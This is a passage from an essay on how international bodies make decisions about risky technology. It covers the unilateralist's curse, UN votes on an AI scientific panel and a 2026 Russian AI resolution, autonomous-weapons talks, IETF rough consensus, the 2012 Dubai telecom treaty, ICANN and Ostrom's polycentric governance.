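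Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support so much caution. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would probably have voted against it. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. IVF is an example closer to embryo editing. Its pioneers in Britain carried on after the Medical Research Council refused to fund them, and the first baby was born in 1978. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that people in the past may have been too obedient for other reasons, in which case some recklessness was a useful correction. This reply is fair, but it doesn't settle whether a given field today has too many rebels or too few.

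### When one member can block

The same formula applies when a decision needs everyone's agreement. Suppose a proposal is good, and each of 20 members has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it bad. If any member can block it, the chance that at least one does is again 64%. With 36 members, the size of UNESCO's bioethics committee, the chance would rise to 84%. If all 193 UN members had a veto, they would block a good proposal 86% of the time, even if each had only a 1% chance of error. The Security Council limits the problem by giving a veto to only five members, but with a 5% chance of error each, they would still block 23% of good proposals. The UN's talks on autonomous weapons have the same problem because they work by consensus.

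Letting anyone act alone therefore leads to too many bad actions, while giving everyone a veto stops too many good ones. In the model, majority voting avoids both errors, but only if the losing side complies.

The cloning talks show a kind of blocking that the model leaves out. The countries that held up the Franco-German treaty also wanted to ban reproductive cloning, so they had not misjudged it. They rejected a narrow ban because they hoped to get a wider one, and the talks produced neither.

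### When the actors think alike

These figures assume that the actors make their mistakes independently, which is rarely true. Scientists read the same journals, and governments consult the same experts. If the 20 laboratories fell into four groups of five, and each group's members always decided alike, there would be only four independent decisions, and the chance that at least one laboratory went ahead would drop from 64% to 19%. If all 20 always decided alike, the chance would be 5%.

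Actors also differ in how likely they are to go ahead. If 20 laboratories decided independently, and 19 each had a 1% chance of going ahead while the last had a 50% chance, there would be a 59% chance that at least one did. Most of that risk would come from the last laboratory, so a regulator would achieve more by identifying it than by warning the other 19. Actors influence one another too. A prison sentence may make others more careful, while one company's success could persuade its rivals to hurry.

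An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) acknowledges that real actors share information and start from different beliefs, and that allowing for this would make the model far more complex. It also notes that majority voting can tolerate some correlation between voters. But if all 20 voters relied on the same report, the vote would go wrong as often as the report did, and the one-in-two-billion figure would not apply.

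## UN votes on AI and on autonomous weapons

In 2025, many governments had no independent report on AI to rely on. The General Assembly set up a scientific panel to write one without holding a vote, although errors in a shared report can mislead everyone who relies on it. Fifteen months later, members split 79 to 57 over a resolution on supporting the panel.

### Agreement in 2024 and 2025

The United States led the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems and respect for human rights. More than 120 other states backed the text, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). China was one of the backers, and in July it led its own resolution on giving developing countries better access to AI, which also passed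 by consensus. The two rivals were cooperating on these first international steps, according to *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*, an Associated Press story published by Asharq Al-Awsat.

Agreement was easy partly because neither resolution required a government to change anything about how its companies built AI.

In September 2024 UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on technology policy that included plans for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Diplomats spent much of 2025 negotiating how the two bodies would work. Their third draft, in June, explicitly limited the plan to non-military AI, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The General Assembly adopted the final text by consensus on 26 August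 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The United States did not ask for a vote, although President Trump had been in office for seven months.

Denmark, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus and said it showed that the UN was still relevant to fast-moving technology, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

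### The vote on the panel's members

The United States asked for a vote on 12 February 2026, when the Assembly had to appoint the panel. Secretary-General Guterres had proposed 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates reviewed by three UN bodies. According to AP, most were AI experts, but the list also included Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who had won the Nobel Peace Prize.

Delegates voted on the list as a whole and approved it by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, and so did Russia and China. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a state-owned bank.

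Another 72 states did not vote at all. The 117 states in favour cast 98% of the votes that counted but made up only 61% of the UN's members.

### What the panel and the Dialogue may do

The panel's members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they are to publish a report assessing existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. They cannot inspect laboratories or make companies hand over data, so they depend on what researchers and companies choose to publish.

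The Assembly also left the panel to decide how to reach its conclusions. According to a United Nations press release, the British delegate urged the new members after the vote to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules. The rules could matter more than the vote, because if the panel required unanimity, a few members could keep a disputed risk out of a report. Under majority rule, the report might include the risk but lose some governments' trust.

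UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) records General Assembly President Annalena Baerbock opening a briefing on the panel for member states on 19 June 2026. The panel had published a preliminary report by 3 July, less than five months after its appointment. The report grouped its findings under three subjects, according to RCC's *Opportunities and Risks of AI* (2026), and Guterres said the panel would help the world separate "science from slop". Because the panel summarises published research, it will probably say more about harms that have already happened than about AGI. Bengio told Glenn that many members worry more about current harms, and this focus suits them.

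The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva that July, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. It is meant to let governments and others discuss policy and look for agreement, and it produces a summary rather than a decision. According to UN Transcripts, one speaker thanked the co-chairs for almost a year of work behind the scenes and called that work more important than what people see on stage. The speaker is probably right, and that favours countries that can afford to keep diplomats working on AI all year.

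The second Dialogue is due in New York in 2027. An earlier draft of the 2025 resolution called for governments to negotiate a declaration for it. Under the final version, the co-chairs will instead consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings", which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. A declaration would not have been binding either, but governments would have had to accept its wording line by line, and others could have quoted it to them later.

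So neither body has the power to license, inspect or forbid anything, which Glenn's proposed AGI agency would have. Both also leave out military AI, which includes some of the uses that people fear most.

### The Russian resolution

On 24 November 2026 Russia put a draft resolution on AI to the Second Committee, the General Assembly's economic and financial committee, in which all members sit. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. Its title, on support for the panel and the Dialogue, sounded uncontroversial. The draft affirmed the UN's central role in discussing AI, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). It also opposed the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations and called for wider access to the technology for developing countries, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's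 *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026).

The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. Russian officials counted 42 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release, gives 47, which is also its figure for a vote on trade that day. The difference doesn't affect the result because abstentions don't count.

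| | Appointing the panel, February | Russian draft, November |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 117 | 79 |
| Against | 2 | 57 |
| Abstained | 2 | 42 |
| Did not vote | 72 | 15 |
| In favour, as a share of votes that counted | 98% | 58% |
| In favour, as a share of all members | 61% | 41% |

A committee's approval is only a recommendation to the full Assembly, which was due to take up the draft in December. Nobody had reported an Assembly vote by 5 December. The same 193 states vote in both bodies, so the result seldom changes much.

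### Why support fell

Absence cannot explain the drop, since far more states took part in November. In February, states were filling seats on a panel they had all agreed to create, and a government that cared about the panel had little reason to vote no. In November, Russia asked them to accept new political language about who controls AI.

Most of the opponents EconoTimes quoted complained about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had properly discussed it. That process was probably the coming review of the Global Digital Compact. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, and Britain said the vote itself showed a lack of consensus. Even Mexico, which voted yes, asked the others to respect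 the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue.

The United States objected to the content. It said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches over others.

Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, dismissed such reasons as pretexts and said Western countries wanted to delay decisions, particularly on sharing technology. This is plausible for the United States, which had also opposed the panel and whose companies would have the most to lose from a campaign against monopoly. It is less plausible for the Europeans, who had helped create the panel and had voted for its members nine months earlier. Russia's war against Ukraine may also have made European governments unwilling to support any Russian text, although no delegation quoted by EconoTimes gave that reason.

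Developing countries did not unite behind the draft either. They negotiate at the UN as the Group of 77 and China, which has more than 130 members. Only 79 states voted yes, including Russia, Belarus and Mexico, which do not belong to the group, so at least 50 of its members voted no, abstained or stayed away. Paraguay voted no. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money poorer countries would need to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue.

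### The American objection

In February, the US delegate, Lauren Lovelace, argued against the panel and the Dialogue, calling them "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

This is weak as a legal argument about the panel. Article 13 of the UN Charter requires the Assembly to start studies and make recommendations that promote cooperation in economic, social, educational and health matters. A panel that summarises AI research fits easily within that mandate. The United States had itself brought AI to the Assembly in 2024, under President Biden.

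The argument is stronger as a warning about what might come later. When the United States voted against a resolution on military AI in 2025, its delegation said the text risked starting down the path towards "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Some people, including Glenn and his panel, do want to follow roughly that path, though the United States could still decline to join any resulting treaty.

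Lovelace also objected to who else has a vote, saying "we will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" if authoritarian regimes that wanted "controlled surveillance societies" might influence them. She promised to work with like-minded countries instead and complained that the UN had chosen the panel's members in a "non-transparent way".

The November draft gives this argument some support. Its five sponsors included Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Nicaragua, none of which holds free elections. If a majority followed these governments on surveillance or censorship, that would be a good reason to distrust the Assembly. But the draft also called for states to protect human rights throughout the life of an AI system. India, Brazil and Mexico, where governments have to win elections, voted for it. Of the panel's 40 members, two are Chinese and two are American.

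The United States faced no consequences for refusing. The panel went ahead with its two American members, and American companies had the same obligations as before. In the Security Council that September, the US representative again opposed global governance of AI, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

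### The case for equal standing

The Group of 77 and China has argued for years that AI will affect its members at least as much as it affects rich countries, and that its members have had little part in making the rules. When the Assembly created the panel, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the group, asked that developing countries be fully included in shaping AI governance. Uruguay repeated the demand in February 2026 and regretted that anyone had called a vote. In November Cuba went further and said developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating AI as well as in using and governing it.

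The UN's earlier finding that 118 states belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives is the best evidence for their complaint. Guterres presented the panel as part of the answer, saying it would let states take part "on an equal footing" whatever their technical capacity. This hope is reasonable, because a health ministry with no AI specialists can read the panel's report but could hardly evaluate a company's claims on its own.

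But equal votes do not bring equal access to chips, electricity or trained models. China has tried to connect the two. Its "Xiong'an Vision", published in October 2026, calls for AI rules centred on the UN and more open-source cooperation with developing countries, according to *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026). China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, has accused some major powers of trying to preserve their lead through monopoly. The offer also serves China's interests, because countries that build their services on Chinese models may come to depend on them, and a UN-centred system would give more influence to a bloc that often votes with China.

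### How few people a majority can represent

When every state has an equal vote, people have very unequal voting weight. Tuvalu has about 10,000 inhabitants and India about 1.46 billion, so Tuvalu has about 146,000 times India's voting weight per inhabitant. On UN population estimates for 2025, the 97 least populous member states have about 283 million people, or roughly 3.5% of humanity, but could pass an ordinary resolution even if every state voted. The 129 least populous, enough for a two-thirds majority, have less than 9%.

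These figures are the extremes. The smallest states include Israel, Qatar, Norway and Nicaragua, which would not easily agree on a text about AI. Still, a majority of states need not represent a majority of people.

Weighting votes by population would reverse the problem. India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil have just over half of the world's people, so their seven governments could outvote the other 186.

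In 1946, with the new UN in mind, the British psychiatrist and mathematician Lionel Penrose proposed a compromise in which each country's vote would be weighted in proportion to the square root of its population. His reasoning starts with how much one citizen can affect their own government's position. If n people each vote yes or no by tossing a coin, one more voter decides the result only if the others split evenly, which has a probability of about √(2/πn). That is about 1 in 125 for Tuvalu's 10,000 people and about 1 in 48,000 for India's 1.46 billion.

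An Indian citizen is therefore only about 380 times less likely than a Tuvaluan to decide their country's position, although India has 146,000 times as many people. If India's delegate has 380 times as much influence in the Assembly as Tuvalu's, the two citizens have the same chance of deciding the outcome. The square roots of the two populations give nearly this ratio, since √1.46 billion is about 38,200 and √10,000 is 100.

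| | One state, one vote | By population | By square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's share of the votes | 0.5% | 18% | 4.6% |
| United States | 0.5% | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Tuvalu | 0.5% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| The 97 smallest states together | 50.3% | 3.5% | 17% |
| Fewest states that can form a majority | 97 | 7 | about 36 |

A country's voting weight can differ from its influence. If three countries have 49, 49 and 2 votes, any two of them form a majority, so the one with 2 votes is as powerful as the others. The difference matters less among 193 members, none of which has close to half the votes.

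Treating votes as independent coin tosses is a bigger problem. People in one country read the same news and often lean the same way, which makes an even split much rarer in a large country than Penrose assumed. If whole countries tend to lean one way or the other, the chance of an even split is roughly inversely proportional to the population itself, and his argument then leads back to weighting by population. His argument also assumes that citizens can vote out their government. North Koreans can't, so no weight would give them any influence over how their country votes.

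Governments have shown little interest in the idea. Poland proposed a square-root rule for the European Union's council of ministers in 2007, and the other members rejected it. At the UN, a new voting rule would require a Charter amendment. Two thirds of the members would have to ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, and most states would be voting to reduce their own influence.

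Weighting votes by population, which would be fairer, would not have helped the United States in November either. India, China and Brazil, which all voted for the Russian draft, together have about 3.1 billion people. The United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay together have about 1.1 billion. The present rule of one vote per country favors Europe, since the European Union's members have 27 votes for 450 million people and India has one vote for more than three times as many.

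### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The UN's talks on autonomous weapons have required every member to agree, so a majority is not enough. These weapons can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, and the operator may not know exactly what a weapon will hit, or when (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). They don't have to use AI, but AI can make their behaviour harder to predict.

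The talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. The parties decided in 2013 to start the talks, which have continued since.

The General Assembly has voted by large majorities for rules on autonomous weapons. Its first resolution on them passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and another passed a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. In October 2026, 163 states, or 84% of the UN's members, supported a resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The International Committee of the Red Cross described the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument.

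The countries with the most advanced weapons have moved away from the majority in votes on other military uses of AI. In 2024 the disarmament committee approved a resolution on military AI by 165 votes to 2, with only Russia and North Korea against, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later the United States, which had voted for that text, voted against a similar one, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. Another 2025 resolution, on the risks of putting AI into the systems that control nuclear weapons, passed by 118 votes to 9, according to the United Nations. The nine included the United States, Russia, France, Israel and North Korea, all of which have nuclear weapons, while few of the 118 countries in favour do.

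### What the parties agreed in November 2026

In September 2026, a group of government experts in Geneva agreed on a text on lethal autonomous weapons (Arab News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). The text set out elements of a possible agreement but did not settle whether the rules would be binding. The parties met from 16 November to decide what to do with it.

About 100 countries wanted a binding treaty soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed any commitment to one, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Several formal meetings earlier in the week were also cancelled because of Russian objections over procedure. The final session ran past 4 a.m. on 21 November.

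The parties agreed to draw up an "instrument" over the next two years. In diplomacy this word covers anything from a treaty to a political declaration, so countries that disagreed about a treaty could all accept the word. The government experts will write the text and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. They also have to decide how much control a person must keep over an attack, and which weapons to ban and which only to restrict. The Red Cross wants to ban weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly.

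Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the decision a significant achievement, though Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. Nakamitsu said a binding treaty was "still open", according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

The agreement to start drafting is progress after so long, but the parties will again need consensus in 2028 to adopt the experts' draft. Russia could block adoption alone, and it sees no need for further restrictions on military AI. Three days after helping to keep binding rules out of the weapons decision, Russia relied on a simple majority in New York to get its resolution on civilian AI through committee.

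### What consensus can still achieve

Defenders of the consensus rule can cite the 1995 ban on laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, which the parties to the same convention agreed to before any army had used such weapons widely. China, Russia and the United States all later accepted the ban. A majority vote could have produced a treaty sooner, but the countries best able to build the weapons might not have joined it.

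Countries that wanted to ban landmines got much less out of the convention. In 1996 its parties agreed only to limit the use of antipersonnel mines, so Canada invited governments that wanted a full ban to negotiate elsewhere. They signed a treaty in 1997, and more than 160 countries eventually joined, but not the United States, Russia or China. Even so, production and trade fell sharply, and the United States stopped using the mines in most places for many years. A treaty can therefore influence countries that refuse to join it, at least when they can do without the weapon.

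The 163 states that voted for a resolution in October could negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the UN, as states did for landmines, or through talks set up by the General Assembly. No single country could block the talks in either case. But armies may find autonomous weapons harder to give up than mines, because drones that choose their own targets keep working when an enemy jams their radio link. The landmine treaty has also weakened under military pressure. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, began to withdraw from it because they wanted the option of using mines against an invasion.

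## Internet standards and the 2012 Dubai treaty conference

Engineers wrote the internet's technical standards, and companies, universities and governments follow them by choice. States never signed the standards, so they cannot withdraw from them as several of Russia's neighbours have begun to withdraw from the treaty banning landmines. Advocates of bottom-up development cite the standards more than any other precedent, and Goertzel takes encouragement from them. In 2012 governments met in Dubai to write a directly rival treaty, which touched on some of the same matters.

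### How a proposal becomes a standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's main standards, including those for addressing data, sending email and encrypting web traffic. It has no formal membership, and anyone can join its mailing lists. People take part as individuals, although their employers usually pay for their time.

An engineer who thinks of a better way for mail servers to encrypt messages can post a description online as an Internet-Draft, which is free and needs nobody's permission. If enough people are interested, a working group adopts the draft and argues over it on a public mailing list. When the group's chair decides it has reached rough consensus, the draft goes to the whole Task Force for a last round of objections. It also needs approval from the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), a committee of senior participants. Software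 makers can then use the published standard or ignore it. A proposal reaches the highest level, Internet Standard, only after at least two independent teams have built versions that work together and people use them widely.

The computer scientist David Clark summed up this approach in a speech in July 1992: "We reject: kings, presidents and voting. We believe in: rough consensus and running code." The engineers had just revolted against a senior committee that had proposed, without consulting them, to base the internet's next addressing system on a design from the International Organization for Standardization, where national bodies vote. The committee backed down. Many governments, including the American one, had supported that organisation's network standards, but working products were slow to appear and the internet's own protocols won.

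### Why five people can outweigh a hundred

Requiring everyone's agreement would let one stubborn person stop any proposal, while majority voting would let a group ignore a real defect. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains how rough consensus avoids both problems. The group has to answer every technical objection, but it doesn't have to satisfy everyone who objects. A good chair therefore asks whether anyone cannot live with a design, and why, rather than whether everyone likes it.

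At meetings the chair may ask people to hum for or against an idea. Hums are hard to count, which helps remind everyone that they are not voting. The chair uses the hums to decide where to start the discussion. Resnick complains that some chairs declare the loudest hum the winner.

In one of his examples, 100 people support a new protocol and five warn that it will congest the network because it cannot slow down. If nobody answers their objection, the group has no consensus.

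In another example, half a dozen experts are designing a protocol. One of them wants to replace a familiar algorithm with a more elegant one. The other five reply that the familiar one works well enough, even on the objector's hardware, and that a new one adds risk. The objector then gets a hundred people, mostly colleagues from the same company, to write in support. The chair asks each of them for new information, and nobody replies. The chair may then declare rough consensus for keeping the familiar algorithm.

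Resnick admits that this decision would be very hard to make and to defend on appeal. But the rule gives people little reason to recruit a crowd, because a hundred accounts repeating an argument that has already been answered add nothing to it. Quadratic voting, by contrast, fails when one person can open many accounts. A newer danger is that someone could use a language model to write a hundred different objections, each needing an answer.

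The IESG's *Last Call* (2013) opened the last round of comments on Resnick's document that October. During that round, *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013) objected that the draft was changing the Task Force's practice under the guise of clarifying it. Older guidelines had said that the "dominant view" of a working group should prevail. The published version quotes those guidelines and acknowledges that its account differs from them, but keeps the account.

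### Why critics call it undemocratic

The chair has to judge which objections matter, and anyone who disagrees must appeal to other experienced participants. In 2022 Eduard Vasilenko wrote on a mailing list for network operators that this was not democracy "even formally, because there is no formal voting". He thought well-connected "bosses" made the decisions and could keep their positions for decades. Eastlake (2022), in *Jon Postel Re*, replied that the Task Force has procedures for appointing and recalling its leaders. A nominating committee fills the senior posts, and its ten voting members are drawn by lot from volunteers who have taken part in enough meetings.

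The lottery is a good answer to the complaint about bosses, but it gives no say to the billions of people who use the internet and have never heard of the Task Force. Some of the Task Force's decisions are political. In 2000, for example, it decided not to consider wiretapping requirements when writing standards. Many users would have approved, but police forces and parliaments also had a legitimate interest, and voters could not remove the people who made the decision.

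### What governments disputed in Dubai

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that began in 1865 by coordinating telegraphs, leaves decisions to governments. Companies and civil society groups attend its main conference as observers without a vote, as the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) explains. (The Internet Society is a non-profit that supports the Task Force.)

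In December 2012, 151 states met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty that dealt largely with how telephone operators connected and paid for international calls. Richard Hill, a former ITU official who had worked on the conference, later defended the result. IP-Watch's *Criticism of the 2012 ITRs not valid says former senior ITU official* (2013) summarises the argument that the treaty needed revising because privatisation, mobile phones and internet-based networks had transformed the industry since 1988.

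According to Fidler's *Internet Governance and International Law* (2013), the conference broke down mainly over whether the treaty should cover the internet. Russia, China and several Arab states had circulated a proposal for much more government control over internet names and addresses, then withdrawn it. The final text, in ITU's *Final Acts of the World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2013), was much milder.

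| Passage | What it says | Why opponents objected |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Member states have a right of access to international telecommunication services | Human rights belong to people, not states |
| Article 6 | States should try to keep networks secure and robust | Governments could use security to justify control |
| Article 7 | States should try to limit unsolicited bulk messages | Governments might read messages to identify spam |
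| Resolution 3 (not binding) | All governments should have an "equal role and responsibility" for international internet governance | It would bring the internet into the ITU's work |

The first article states that the regulations do not address the content of communications. That was meant to reassure opponents of the spam clause, but a government would find it hard to tell spam from a political newsletter without looking at the content. The digital rights group Access Now found in its *Brief on Outcome of the World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2013) that the most threatening proposals had failed, but that some provisions might still legitimise more government authority over the internet.

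The ITU normally works by consensus, but late one night the chairman asked delegates to raise their nameplates so that he could gauge support for Resolution 3, and then declared it adopted. When Spain asked whether that had been a vote, he said it had not. Resnick objects to the same practice when chairs use a hum to end a discussion.

The next day Iran called for a vote on the states' right of access, which some countries under American sanctions wanted. The proposal passed 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions. The United States then refused to sign the treaty. Britain, Canada and Australia also refused, according to eWeek's *WCIT Treaty Talks End in Dubai With Walkout of U.S., Allies*.

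The chairman counted 89 states that signed the treaty on 14 December and 55 that did not, according to Naharnet's *89 ITU Members Sign Controversial U.N. Telecom Treaty*. eWeek's figure for non-signatories, the United States and 55 others, is one too high. The list in ITU's *The following Member States have signed the WCIT-12 Final Acts* includes 38 African countries, 26 from Asia and the Middle East, 18 from the Americas and six former Soviet republics. Turkey was the only signatory from the ITU's western European region. Russia, China and Iran signed, but so did Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and South Africa, so the split was not simply between democracies and dictatorships.

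The ITU's secretary-general, Hamadoun Touré, said the signatories represented most of the world's people and "the great majority of the world's unconnected people", according to ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai*. The first claim was barely true. The second was an exaggeration, since India, which had more people offline than any other country, did not sign.

### Two versions of one treaty

Countries that refused the new regulations faced no penalty. The regulations took effect in January 2015 for the states that had accepted them, and the others kept the 1988 version. The 1988 version also still applies between a state that accepted the new text and one that did not.

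Three expert groups have since tried to resolve this. The latest could not agree whether to suspend the talks, set up another group or hold a new conference, according to ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026). European members surveyed their telephone and network operators and found none that used the treaty's regulations. A regional body of mostly former Soviet states found that its operators did use them. It wants a new conference and argues that countries with no interest in the treaty should not stop the others from improving it. The Internet Society opposes another conference because it fears a repeat of 2012.

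In November 2026, 179 ITU member states met in Doha and agreed by consensus on priorities that included developing international AI standards, according to IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026). CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* notes that the closing announcement did not settle what role the ITU should play in internet governance.

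### The end of American oversight

Some parts of the internet need a central list. Without one, two organisations could use the same domain name, and browsers could not reliably open the right site. Jon Postel, a researcher in California, kept the main lists for years under US government contracts. In 1998 a new Californian non-profit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), took over the job under contract with the US Department of Commerce. The department also had to approve changes to the root zone, the master list of endings such as .com and .br. Other governments disliked this arrangement, which helps to explain why many of them wanted an "equal role" in Dubai.

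In March 2014, nine months after Edward Snowden began revealing the extent of American surveillance, the department announced that it would give up its role. It ruled out any plan that would hand the job to other governments or an intergovernmental body. Engineers, companies, governments and civil society groups spent two years working out a replacement. Four American states sued to stop the transfer, but a federal judge refused to block it, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016.

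Groups representing ICANN's participants can now reject its budget and remove its directors. Governments sit on an advisory committee, and if they agree on a piece of advice, ICANN's board needs a 60% vote to reject it. This gives governments more influence than they have in the Task Force, but much less than in the ITU.

Unlike Task Force standards, ICANN's rules are also binding by contract. The companies that run endings such as .com sign contracts with ICANN and can lose that role if they break them. In 2022 Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's .ru ending because of the invasion. ICANN refused, saying that it had to stay neutral. The refusal kept Russians connected, but it was a private organisation's decision about a matter that affected a whole country.

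The UN has come to accept this arrangement. In December 2025 the General Assembly reviewed the World Summit on the Information Society, a process that began with summits in 2003 and 2005. Members agreed in the *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) that internet governance must remain "multi-stakeholder", with governments, companies, engineers and civil society all taking part. They also gave permanent status to the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting without decision-making powers. The text passed by consensus despite disagreement over how far state sovereignty should limit the multi-stakeholder approach, according to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session*.

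### Does nobody own the internet?

Anyone can read the internet's basic standards and build on them without paying a membership fee. But the internet began as an American public project. The Defense Department paid for its predecessor, the ARPANET, from 1969 and for early work on the internet's protocols, and the National Science Foundation funded a main network until 1995. The 21 people at the Task Force's first meeting, in 1986, were all researchers with US government funding. The engineers could spend years on an open system partly because the government was paying and did not need a profit.

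Companies now pay most of the participants. Resnick worked for the chipmaker Qualcomm when he wrote his guide. In 2021 the computer scientist Stephen McQuistin and colleagues reported that North America's share of the people writing the Task Force's documents had fallen from about 75% in 2001 to 44% in 2020, while Europe's had risen from about 17% to 40%. Most of the rest were in Asia, and very few were in Africa or South America. Ten employers, including Cisco and Huawei, accounted for roughly a third of authors. African countries supplied 38 of the 89 signatures in Dubai. A process that is formally open to everyone can still leave out most of the world. An African government that wanted a say had good reason to prefer the ITU.

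A few companies also dominate the services that run on the open standards. Anyone can set up a mail server, but Google and Microsoft handle much of the world's email. Amazon, Microsoft and Google receive more than 60% of what businesses spend on renting computing power. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted banks, games and messaging apps in many countries. Mark Nottingham, a longtime participant in the Task Force, argued in a 2023 document in its own series that standards can help counter such concentration but cannot prevent many forms of it. Customers may still all choose the same company even when open standards let others enter the market.

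### When overlapping authorities succeed

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how people manage fisheries, forests and irrigation systems without a single owner or ruler. She called many of their arrangements polycentric, meaning they had several decision-making centres that were formally independent but took account of one another.

One of Elinor Ostrom's examples is the fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred fishers had been fighting over the best spots. They agreed to list the spots, draw lots for them each September and move along by one spot every day, so that everyone got a turn at the good ones. The system needed few inspectors because a fisher who took someone else's spot would run into the person whose turn it was.

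Ostrom found that such arrangements last when people know who may use the resource, can help change the rules and can easily check on one another. Penalties should start small and grow for repeat offenders, disputes should be easy to settle, and the state should respect people's right to organise. Larger systems need several layers, because different tasks suit different scales. In her studies of American police, small departments often patrolled neighbourhoods as well as large ones did, but it made sense for them to share a crime laboratory.

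The internet meets several of these conditions. In February 2008 Pakistan's main telecom company tried to block YouTube at home and accidentally told networks worldwide to send it YouTube's traffic. Operators elsewhere noticed quickly because the site had become unreachable, and they restored the correct routes within about two hours without needing a treaty or a global internet police force.

Dangerous AI would be a harder case because people outside a company cannot easily see what it is training, and the first visible sign of a mistake might be serious harm. Ostrom also valued having many authorities because they could try different rules and learn from failures, but that works only if people can recover from the failures. In her later work on climate change, she argued that cities and regions should act without waiting for a global treaty, but warned that polluting activity could move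 to places with weaker rules, as gene-editing companies might.

### Why compatibility is easier than safety

Voluntary standards work best when breaking them mainly hurts whoever breaks them. A company whose computers use a different protocol from everyone else's cannot reach anyone. But a company may save money and launch first by skipping a safety test.

| | Using a shared protocol | Testing for safety |
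|---|---|---|
| Both follow the standard | 10 each | 8 each |
| Only one follows it | 0 each | 3 for the follower, 10 for the other |
| Neither follows it | 0 each | 4 each |

Once both companies use the protocol, either would lose 10 by leaving, so nobody has to enforce it. With safety testing, a company earns more by skipping the tests whatever its rival does. It earns 10 instead of 8 if the rival tests, and 4 instead of 3 if the rival doesn't. So both skip the tests and earn 4 each, when they could have earned 8 each by testing. The table also leaves out anyone else the untested product might hurt.

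The internet has had a problem of the second kind for decades. Attackers can flood a website with traffic that carries false return addresses. In 2000 the Task Force published a recommendation that networks filter out such traffic before it leaves. Filtering costs a network money but mostly protects other networks, and a quarter of a century later many still don't filter properly.

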